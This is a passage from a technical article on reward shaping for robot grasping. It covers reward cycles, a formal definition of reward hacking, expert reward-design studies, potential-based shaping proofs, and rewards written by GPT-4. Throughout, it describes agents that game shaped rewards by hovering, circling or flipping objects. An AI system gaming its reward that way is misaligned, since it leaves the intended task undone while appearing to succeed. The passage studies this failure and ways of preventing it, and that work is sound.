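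Some reward functions deliberately penalize failure heavily. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), a hand-like robot above a table has to pick up an object and hold it close to its base. It receives 0.8 for touching the object with at least two appendages and up to 2 for having the object near the base. Dropping a held object incurs a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. If these were the only terms and γ were 0.99, a robot touching the object would need a 31% chance of keeping hold of it for lifting to be worthwhile. Without the penalty, it would still need a 29% chance, because most of the loss from a drop comes from ending the episode. The robot still learned to pick up objects. The researchers built a physical version and gave it ten attempts at each of 24 objects. It failed all ten attempts only with a salt container, the heaviest object.

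*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends calculating break-even chances like these, which it calls indifference points, and comparing them with the risk that people would accept. A break-even chance of 50% is too low for a wine glass and far too high for a wooden cube. By choosing h and s, the designer of a grasping reward sets this number, usually without noticing.

### Reward cycles

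A robot can collect a steady shaping reward by moving back and forth if the reward for approaching the object exceeds the penalty for retreating the same distance. DexForce's guide gives example weights of 2.0 for progress and 0.5 for retreat. With distances in metres, moving 2 cm toward the object and 2 cm back earns 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If each movement takes one step, the robot averages 0.015 per step, which is above the limit of 0.01 for a single success reward of 1.

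*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a small worked example. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100, and each step gives a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a step forward and back gains 1 and leaves the bicycle where it was. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more reward than any ride to the goal.

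With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51, while riding directly to the goal from the fourth position before it is worth about 103, so the best policy is again to ride to the goal. If the goal reward were only 40, going back and forth would be better. As with hovering, whether the cycle changes the best policy depends on how the steady reward compares with the final one. Subtracting 3 for each backward step removes the incentive to cycle, regardless of the goal reward.

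#### The bicycle experiment of 1998

Klassen's example simplifies a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a particular place.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), a Danish magazine article by Randløv (1998), describes how hard it was for a program to learn just to balance. The program received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of the lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. It learned only from a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average over 40 runs, the program fell about 500 times before it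 could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal, with no penalty for driving away. The program "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point", and they noted that their reward had encouraged this.

A bicycle riding in circles far from its goal approaches the goal during half of each lap and moves away during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, a lap with a 50-metre radius earns reward for 100 metres of approach, even though the bicycle ends where it began. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to shaping rewards that lack the potential-based form.

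A reward for passing checkpoints can also create a cycle if the checkpoints reappear. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the program received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. With that reward, the best policy was to go in circles hitting the same blocks, without finishing the race. A contact bonus that a gripper can earn repeatedly by tapping a cube has the same fault.

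### A formal definition of reward hacking

Hovering, cycling and flipping a brick all earn reward without doing the job, but a designer would like to know whether a reward allows such behaviour before training starts. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two rewards, the proxy and the true reward, over a set of policies. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its average return under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

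J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the two reward functions are *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair, because the proxy, though incomplete, never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

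Ignoring differences in value can be harmless or harmful, depending on how large the differences are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each, the true reward and the proxy are also an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy ranks those two rooms higher.

The main theorem shows that once the set includes every policy that chooses its actions with some probability, an unhackable pair must rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. The argument is easiest to follow for a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose between the best policy and the worst. Both returns rise steadily as the weight moves towards the best policy. For any third policy, one coin weight matches its proxy return and one matches its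 true return. If the two weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable. If the weights agree for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to robots without the coin, and to sets containing only policies that are close to the best. They also prove that an interesting unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set containing policies that behave differently.

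Applied to the Lego weights, the definition covers rewards that can trap learning at a worse policy, as well as those that change which policy is best. An arm that grasps successfully 40% of the time and gets no reward otherwise averages 0.10 per step, compared with 0.125 for hovering. The proxy therefore ranks hovering above the clumsy arm, while the task reward ranks them the other way round. This makes the pair hackable even though a skilled grasp scores highest under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues chose a definition that isn't limited to the best policy because learning algorithms often stop at a worse one.

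Nearly every proximity reward is hackable under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, so the label does little to identify which rewards will cause trouble. Potential-based shaping is an exception because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They suggest that later work weight each pair of policies that the proxy ranks wrongly by how likely training is to encounter it.

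The definition also doesn't distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes this distinction but describes the boundary as fuzzy. A gripper that flips a brick to earn its lifting reward is exploiting the reward. If it instead wedges the brick into the table until the simulator throws it upwards, it is exploiting the physics, and the designer should usually fix the simulator first.

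### How often it happens

Few controlled studies, even from 2025 and 2026, measure how often robots exploit a shaped reward in manipulation. Papers usually report success rates, but a low success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that hovers near the object to collect reward from one that never learned to reach.

The closest recent comparison, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), trained a simulated human arm to press buttons and point at targets. Its rewards combined a distance term, a bonus for completing the task and a penalty for effort. In the button task, policies trained without the bonus or without the distance term succeeded less than 25% of the time. With only the bonus and the effort penalty, the arm didn't start moving. In the pointing task, the arm trained with only the bonus learned to reach only targets near its starting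 position.

In one failure in that study, the reward does seem to have made the wrong behaviour optimal. When the effort penalty was too large, one version of the arm bent, rose towards the buttons and stopped below them. The effort saved by stopping short probably outweighed the penalty for the remaining distance, although the result doesn't rule out that the arm got stuck on a poor policy during learning. Among the policies that worked well, those trained with a squared distance term were considerably slower, as one would expect, because the term's slope shrinks to zero near the target.

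In 2022 work cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxy rewards for several environments outside grasping. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Because the proxies were imperfect by design, we can't infer much from this rate about rewards that a careful designer has tried to get right.

#### Thirty experts and a thirsty robot

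In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then recruited 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train the best agent they could, with a $10 bonus for the ten best.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as few of 200 steps hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Although any of the available algorithms could learn from a sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger, 97% of participants added shaping.

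Booth and colleagues checked directly whether the experts' rewards changed the optimum, since the grid is small enough to compute a reward's best policy without trial-and-error learning. They counted a reward as valid if its best policy did as well as the best policy for the sparse reward, wherever the food and water were. When these were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts.

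One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the values seems sensible. Drinking gives a steady reward of 0.3, while an agent that leaves for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way. A gripper that hovers near an object to collect proximity rewards instead of grasping it shows the same problem.

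The participants' spoken comments suggest how this happens. Most (83%) described judging how good each situation was and assigning numbers to match, but only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A designer who checks only that grasping earns more than reaching, and lifting more than grasping, also overlooks this accumulation.

The study also found rewards whose optimal policy was correct but that worked only with particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, but their criterion may overstate the problem because a final reward counts as overfitted even if it is the best choice for the other two algorithms.

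Separate computer experiments support the general point. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings for discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had almost no correlation, at 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. One reward's average score was between 5,000 and 20,000 with γ = 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 with γ = 0.8.

These results all come from one grid world, and 7 of the 30 experts were undergraduates. A grasping reward has many more parts, so a designer can make more mistakes but also has more reason to spend longer than an hour on it.

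### Testing a reward for distortion

The easiest test is to record task success separately from reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* advises defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting both returns. If shaped return keeps rising while success stays flat, the robot is getting better at something other than the task. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern that is harder to detect, in which shaped and true returns rise together for a while before the true return suddenly collapses, so checking only early in training isn't enough.

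For each task, *Support2Sim* (2026) trains one policy with a staged reward and another with a sparse one, and changes nothing else. It measures lifting separately from completing the task. A lift counts only if the object's lowest point stays at least 5 cm above its starting support for a second while the robot grasps it, so flipping a brick wouldn't count. If a policy often lifted the object but rarely completed the task, that would suggest a problem after the grasp.

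It then selects the version of each policy with the highest success rate. This is a sensible way to get a useful robot, but it can hide a distortion. If success peaked halfway through training and then fell as the robot learned to hover, the selected version would come from before the fall, and only the full training curves would show the decline.

Before training, a designer can look for changes in the optimal behaviour by scripting a few behaviours and scoring them with the reward. The table shows these scores for three invented rewards in a 150-step episode with γ = 0.99. The gripper reaches the object at step 40, then either hovers until the end or lifts the object at step 60.

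| Reward near the object | Reward for the lift | Return from hovering | Return from lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per step | 1 once, and the episode ends | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 per step | 1 once, and the episode ends | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 per step | 1 per step until step 150 | 4.5 | 33.8 |

Only the first reward makes hovering the better choice. The comparison has to use the discount factor and ending rule from training, since changing either can reverse the result. A late lift, a failed grasp and a back-and-forth movement are also worth scripting. Scripted tests cover only the tricks the designer has thought of, so passing them doesn't prove that the optimum is right.

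If the scripted lift scores well above the scripted hover and the trained robot hovers anyway, a learning trap is more likely. A designer can test this by taking a working policy, or making one from demonstrations, and training it further under the suspect reward. If the policy keeps lifting, the reward probably supports the task and the original robot never learned to do it. If the policy drifts to hovering, the reward is at fault. Starting some episodes from later stages gives similar information and may also get the robot out of the trap. *Support2Sim* begins 15% of its training episodes with the target already in the gripper and another 10% with it held above the goal.

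Removing one reward term at a time and retraining with several random seeds can show which term is responsible, but a term can be both necessary and harmful. Removing the distance term will often lower success because the robot no longer finds the object, as happened with the simulated arm and its buttons. The term may still cause hovering. A fairer test is to reduce its weight gradually once the robot can grasp.

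The designer should also watch complete episodes, including some with high reward and no success. A graph may show that the robot earned its reward near the cube, but a video shows whether it waited there with open fingers, tapped the cube repeatedly or closed its fingers on the edge of the table.

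## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Scoring scripted behaviours can expose a reward that favours hovering, but only if the designer thought to script a hover. One form of shaping reward rules out a changed optimum in advance. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

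F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

This form is like the earlier reward for a change in distance, but it adds a factor γ so that gains and losses cancel exactly in a discounted return.

### The proof

Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

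Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here R is the task reward for the step, E takes the average over the states s′ that might follow, and max picks the best next action a′. Klassen sets out the proof in his slides. The first step subtracts Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)] − Φ(s)

The second step adds γΦ(s′) and takes it away again. Because Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, the subtraction can go inside the max:

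Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the best possible returns under the shaped reward.

Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). Suppose closing the gripper is worth 0.70 in some state and waiting is worth 0.69. If the potential there is 0.80, the values become −0.10 and −0.11, and closing is still better by 0.01.

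Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any policy, so this kind of shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. It preserves the ranking of bad policies too, which matters for learning traps. The clumsy arm that lifts the Lego brick one time in ten now ranks above the arm that hovers, as it does under the task reward.

### Why other forms are not safe in general

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions, any added reward that lacks this form could make a policy that is worse under the original reward the best under the new one.

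The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose a shaping reward adds up to 3 along one route between two arrangements of arm and cube, and to 1 along another. If the second route is better by 1 under the task reward, shaping makes the first route score higher. To leave the best policy unchanged in every possible task, the shaping reward must therefore have the same total along every route between the same two states. The designer can then pick a reference state and define each state's potential as the total shaping reward collected on the way there from the reference state. The shaping reward for any step is the difference between the potentials of the states it connects.

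A designer who knows the task can also use some rewards that are not potential-based, such as a hovering bonus of 0.005 per step. In the earlier scripted comparison, lifting still earned more than hovering with this bonus.

### The gripper and the cube again

The familiar distance reward can be used as the potential, Φ = 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance to the cube in metres. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Φ is 0.0049 at 30 cm from the cube and 0.8026 at 2 cm.

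| What the gripper does in one step | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from 30 cm to 2 cm | 0.99 × 0.8026 − 0.0049 | 0.790 |
| Stays at 2 cm | 0.99 × 0.8026 − 0.8026 | −0.008 |
| Moves from 2 cm back to 30 cm | 0.99 × 0.0049 − 0.8026 | −0.798 |

A real arm would need many steps to cover 28 cm, but using one step keeps the arithmetic short. The arm earns a large reward once for approaching, then receives a small penalty for each step it hovers. The ordinary distance reward would instead give it 0.80 for each step of hovering.

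Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because the potentials in between cancel, as the intermediate distances did in the reward for progress. As n grows, the first term shrinks to nothing and the total tends to −Φ(s₀), or −0.005 here. A gripper that hovers forever ends up with this total, and so does one that never moves or one that swings back and forth.

### Why learning can still speed up

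A reward that adds the same total to every policy can still help, because policies receive it at different times. A gripper that moves to the cube receives 0.79 immediately, long before it lifts anything.

Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values and corrects one entry after each step. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't but whose estimates all start higher by Φ(s), and showed that both make the same corrections when given the same experiences.

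For example, both learners have the same error on the gripper's first move. The shaped learner's estimates start at 0 and it receives a reward of 0.790, so its estimate is too low by 0.790. The other learner receives no reward, but its estimates start at 0.0049 for the old position and 0.8026 for the new one. Its error is 0.99 × 0.8026 − 0.0049, which is also 0.790. Most exploration rules depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in the same state, so the two learners also behave alike.

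A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that when the initial values are too low, the time a learner needs to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The dinner plate from earlier shows a different kind of bad guess. If Φ depends on the distance to the plate's centre, moving from just above the centre to the rim loses the robot about 0.57 in shaping reward, although the gripper can only grasp the rim. The best policy still goes to the rim, but the robot has to learn that the reward for grasping outweighs this loss.

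The best guess for the potential would be the true value function. The shaped reward is then zero on average for the best action and negative for any other, as in the block-stacking rewards that Camacho and colleagues used. Even this potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tried it with a program that had to cross a 25 × 25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The program learned quickly when its initial value estimates were 0. When they were 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps, because the shaping rewards were too small to outweigh the wrong initial estimates.

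#### Shorter waits for feedback

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit of shaping through the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions a program has to make before the rewards show which first action was best. The learning time of their simple algorithm grows exponentially with this horizon. For example, with four possible actions and predictable results, there are 16 sequences of two actions to compare, but 1,024 sequences of five. For a given horizon, the learning time depends on the number of states that a good policy visits, not on the total number of states.

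They also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. Average distance first reached 11 metres after 1,400 episodes when the shaping reward came after every action, 2,700 when it came as an average after every 5 actions, 4,500 when it came as an average after every 15, and 7,000 without shaping. The three shaped versions provided much the same information, so the delay seems to account for most of the difference between them. The argument applies to any informative shaping reward, potential-based or not.

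#### Fewer places to search

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much of the environment a program has to explore. The paper modifies an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It assumes that the designer can roughly estimate each state's value and that the true value is at most β times the estimate. The modified algorithm reduces the bonus where the estimate is low and caps each state's learned value at β times the estimate.

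The cap lets the algorithm stop searching whole regions. If it caps the value of every position behind the robot's base at 0.05, and the robot has already found a way to earn 0.30, there is no reason to search behind the base. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the program starts in the middle and a good estimate removes half the maze from the search. The term that grows fastest over time in their bound on the return lost during learning counts only the states that the estimate could not rule out.

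This proof applies to a modified algorithm and doesn't carry over directly to a robot trained with PPO and an added shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) extends the approach by learning upper and lower bounds on the values from existing data. Its experiments use small artificial problems where the values are stored in a table.

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, show a limit on what potential-based shaping can do. They measure a task's difficulty by the reward a program has to forgo to travel between two states, using the pair for which this amount is largest. In a large class of tasks, shaping can at most halve or double this amount. The measure is used in worst-case guarantees for algorithms that explore systematically, so a robot that explores mostly at random might gain far more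 than a factor of two.

### What happens when the episode ends

If the episode stops at step n, the cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ). The designer can remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only condition on the potential for finite-length episodes.

A nonzero potential at the end of an episode can change the best policy. Suppose the potential is five times as large as before, a lift earns 1 and ends the episode, and pressing too hard on the table triggers a safety stop that also ends it. Leaving out the starting term, which is the same in both cases, a robot that triggers the stop at step 40 with the gripper 2 cm from the cube earns 0.67 × 4.0, or about 2.7. A robot that lifts the cube at step 100 earns 0.37 × (1 + 5), or about 2.2, so the safety stop earns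 more. If the final potential is set to zero, the stop earns nothing and the lift earns 0.37.

Setting the final potential to zero subtracts the robot's current potential from its reward in the last step. With the original potential, a robot that lifts the cube with its fingers exactly around it gets 1 − 1 = 0 for that step. With the potential five times as large, it gets 1 − 5 = −4. The theorem still holds, since the robot received the same amount while approaching the cube, but the first successful lift now produces a large negative reward, and the algorithm may at first learn to avoid lifting.

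Müller and Kudenko derive a range for the potential that avoids this. If estimates start at 0 and only success earns a task reward of 1, the potential should stay between 0 and 1, so that an initial success raises the estimate and an initial failure lowers it. Only the task reward can provide the incentive to finish.

Müller and Kudenko say the potential also has to be zero in the last state before a time limit cuts the episode off. A gripper hovering at 2 cm then loses 0.80 at the cut-off, and a policy that doesn't receive the remaining time as an input can't predict when this will happen. Some training code treats the time limit as an interruption and adds the estimated value of the last state to the return. The task hasn't really ended then, so the potential should keep its normal value.

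### Small steps and neural networks

Potential-based shaping can also penalise progress. Since γ is below 1, a step towards the cube earns a positive reward only if the potential rises by more than about 1% of its current value. At 30 cm, where the potential is tiny, almost any movement towards the cube is enough. At 2 cm, the potential has to rise by 0.008, which takes about 0.8 mm of movement. An arm that makes 20 decisions a second would therefore earn a negative reward at every step of a careful final approach if it moved slower than about 1.7 cm per second.

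A negative potential has the opposite fault. With Φ = −d, a gripper waiting 30 cm away earns 0.003 per step, and it can even back away by almost 3 mm per step without losing reward. Müller and Kudenko derive both effects. For positive potentials, they write that the problem occurs at low values, but their inequality puts it at high values, close to the goal. Neither effect changes the best policy, because the robot still collects the same total in the end, but both make the immediate feedback misleading, which defeats the purpose of shaping.

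Wiewiora's proof covers tables of values, and he left the case of continuous states open. A neural network doesn't store separate values, so correcting one estimate also shifts others, including those for states the robot has never visited. Müller and Kudenko tested how much the initial values matter for networks by adding a constant to the potential of every state except final ones. This constant doesn't favor any of those states over another and only adds a fixed amount b to every reward before the end.

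In one test, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step and the car's speed as the potential. Of the shifts tested, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that reliably solved the task, and b = 1, which cancels the −1, did best. In another test, a cart has to balance a pole, with a reward of 1 per step. Shifts of zero or below did better than training without shaping, while positive shifts left performance close to zero. Under the theorem, all these shaped rewards are equivalent if the final potentials are zero, but some of them prevented the network from learning.

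### Advice that doesn't fit a potential

A potential describes how good a situation is, but people often give advice about actions, such as "close the gripper now". One extension lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes a difficulty with this. Suppose an expert recommends closing the gripper in two neighbouring states and gives closing a potential of 1 in both. If the robot closes in the first state and keeps closing in the second, the difference in potential is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice has no effect.

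They proposed letting the program work out the potential itself. The designer writes any advice reward A, and a second value function learns from −A while the robot trains. Once this function has settled, it satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A + γΦ(s′, a′),

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A. The robot receives the advice reward in potential-based form.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid, with advice that rewarded every move to the right or down, towards the goal. A program that received the advice as an ordinary reward got worse over time because it found a cycle, much as in the bicycle example. With the converted reward, the program learned faster than it did without advice.

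Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in the proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The original argument corrected the robot's values with the initial potential, which was zero, so no correction seemed necessary. The right correction uses the current potential, which differs for each action. The converse of the 1999 theorem also suggests that the proof was wrong, because if the converted reward really equals an arbitrary advice reward, it can't be safe in general.

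Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the error on a 2 × 2 grid with advice to move away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration. The correctly adjusted method did, but even good advice made it learn more slowly than no advice. The potential keeps changing during training, so the current correction no longer matches the rewards the robot received earlier.

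Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential that depends only on the state can change during training without changing the best policy, as long as the reward subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on arrival. This is useful for a robot with a noisy camera. If the distance estimate is 3 cm too short at one step, the robot receives too much reward at that step and loses the excess at the next, whereas under an ordinary distance reward it would keep the excess.

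#### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the task reward unchanged. It learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. To choose an action, the robot adds the two, with a weight on the advice that falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, it uses only the task values. The method learned faster than training without advice on the 20 × 20 grid and on a pole-balancing task, and it recovered from the bad advice on the small grid.

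The researchers chose the fading time to suit the advice. On the small grid, 5 episodes worked best for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good a proximity reward is would have to find the right fading time by trial and error.

Designers can also fade out an ordinary proximity reward by multiplying it by a weight that shrinks to zero. The robot then trains on the task reward alone, so hovering is no longer optimal. But its value estimates still include the old reward until further training corrects them, and a robot that has stopped trying to lift may not start again. Explicit shaping avoids the outdated estimates because it never includes the advice in the task values.

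### Tests on robots

Gupta and colleagues remarked in 2022 that designers rarely use potential-based shaping and usually write rewards that could be biased. A year later, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, using a simulated humanoid learning to run. The task reward covered speed and turning, and included penalties for things like high motor torque. They added three common shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and the position of the leg joints, and applied them either directly to the reward or as potentials. They trained each version ten times.

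Potential-based shaping gave slightly higher task returns and reached them slightly sooner, though the researchers call the gain in speed marginal. Its variance between runs was also lower, at 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. The clearest difference appeared when they changed the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to these changes than direct shaping. With large direct weights, the robot pursued the shaping reward at the expense of the task, especially when the reward was for staying upright, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

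Direct shaping kept the robots' body height closer to the designers' hand-picked target of 0.60 m than potential-based shaping did. Robots with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 m, and those with potential-based shaping at 0.639 m. The potential still guided the robot early on but left it freer to run at a height that suited the task.

The researchers did not use the exact form from the theorem. Training was unstable with γ in the shaping term, so they replaced it with 1 there and kept a discount factor of 0.99 for the return, and they acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. The size of the departure is easy to work out:

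Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The simplified reward equals the exact one plus 1% of an ordinary reward for being in a good state. With the gripper 2 cm from the cube, this extra reward is 0.008 per step. Hovering there would have to earn more than 0.01 per step to be worth more than a single lifting reward of 1, so the simplification is harmless in this example. If the potential were twice as large, hovering would be worth more than lifting.

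A runner receives informative task rewards at every step. Shaping can save far more time when the task reward is sparse, as it is for lifting, so the speedup in learning may be larger for grasping than the small one seen in running.

Recent manipulation work uses potential-based shaping for several reasons, one of which is faster learning. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) trains a robot to push an object into a position where a gripper can grasp it. A learned measure gives the distance from the object's current position to the nearest graspable one. According to the paper, rewarding this distance directly can make learning slow because credit for a useful push arrives late. The method therefore turns the distance into a potential and rewards the change in potential.

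Its formula for this reward consists only of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Without any task reward, this would give every policy the same return in an endless episode, and the robot would have nothing to optimise. In a finite episode, the remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ) would become the objective, rewarding the robot for finishing near a graspable position. This may well be what a designer wants, but the theorem then gives no guarantee, because the potential has replaced the task reward.

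*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and adds a separate shaping reward that uses a learned estimate of progress as the potential. It argues that the shaping rewards add up to a constant that depends only on the starting state. For a task that ends on completion, this requires the potential to be zero at the end, where an estimate of progress would normally be highest.

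*Beyond Pixels* also adds a learned potential to a success signal of 0 or 1, for real robots, with the stated aim of avoiding reward hacking. The theorem supports this only for hacking that the shaping reward would introduce. If the success signal is wrong, the best policy under the shaped reward is wrong in the same way. For example, if a robot's lifting reward depends on the height of a brick's bottom face, the robot will still do best by flipping the brick, whatever potential the designer adds, and a well-chosen potential may help it learn to flip the brick sooner.

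## Rewards written or learned by models

A designer who uses potential-based shaping still has to write both the potential and the task reward. Researchers have tried two ways of using models to do this work. In one, a language model writes the reward as code, which runs on measurements from a simulator. In the other, a learned network called a *reward model* assigns the reward directly from images or video.

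### Language models that write reward code

In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, which uses the language model GPT-4 to write rewards. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a plain-language task description, and returns a reward function in Python. Eureka trains a policy on that reward, sends GPT-4 the results, asks for a better version and repeats the cycle. Text2Reward, published by Xie, Zhao and colleagues the same year, uses a similar cycle. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, credit Eureka with solving simulated tasks that sparse reward could not, and Text2Reward with results on real robots.

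Every revision requires another training run, so Turcato and colleagues looked for a reward that would work the first time. With their system, ARCHIE, the user describes the task and what counts as success and failure. GPT-4 turns this description into a shaping reward and two tests, one for success and one for failure. The episode ends when either test is met.

The size of the final reward comes from a fixed formula. If an episode lasts at most T steps, and the positive shaping terms add up to B at the moment of success, the robot receives

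10 × T × max(B, 1).

If those terms were never higher earlier in the episode, this is at least ten times everything the robot could have collected on the way. It also removes the incentive to hover. In the experiments T was 1,000 and γ was 0.99, so with each step of waiting the robot would gain at most B and lose at least 100B.

The researchers tested the formula separately on three simple tasks in a two-dimensional simulation. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten rewards with the formula and ten without it, from otherwise identical prompts, and the researchers trained ten agents on each reward. Agents trained on rewards that used the formula solved all three tasks consistently, and the others were much less reliable. GPT-4 had chosen sensible terms in both cases, so the improvement came from the formula, a rule people wrote, which guaranteed that the sizes of the terms were compatible.

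#### The distance and closing terms return

In one of the paper's ten robot tasks, the gripper starts close to a blue cube and has to lift it 5 cm without disturbing a red one. The prompt for GPT-4 included an example reward for picking up a cube and advice on writing rewards, such as rewarding finger contact in grasping tasks. The table compares the example reward with the one GPT-4 wrote.

| Part of the reward, per step | Example in the prompt | GPT-4's reward |
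|---|---|---|
| Distance d from gripper to cube, in metres | −d | −d |
| Each finger touching the cube | 1 | 3 |
| Raising the cube by 5 cm | 50 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 kept the distance term, tripled the contact bonus, dropped a factor of 1,000 from the height term and added a small penalty for moving the red cube. Touching the cube with both fingers therefore earns 6 per step, while raising it almost to the target adds less than 0.05. Giving nearly all the reward for contact is a familiar mistake in hand-written rewards. The reward for lifting a vial out of a rack has a similar imbalance. It gives 10 per step while the vial hasn't moved sideways, 2 for finger contact, and 0.1 for raising the vial by 10 cm.

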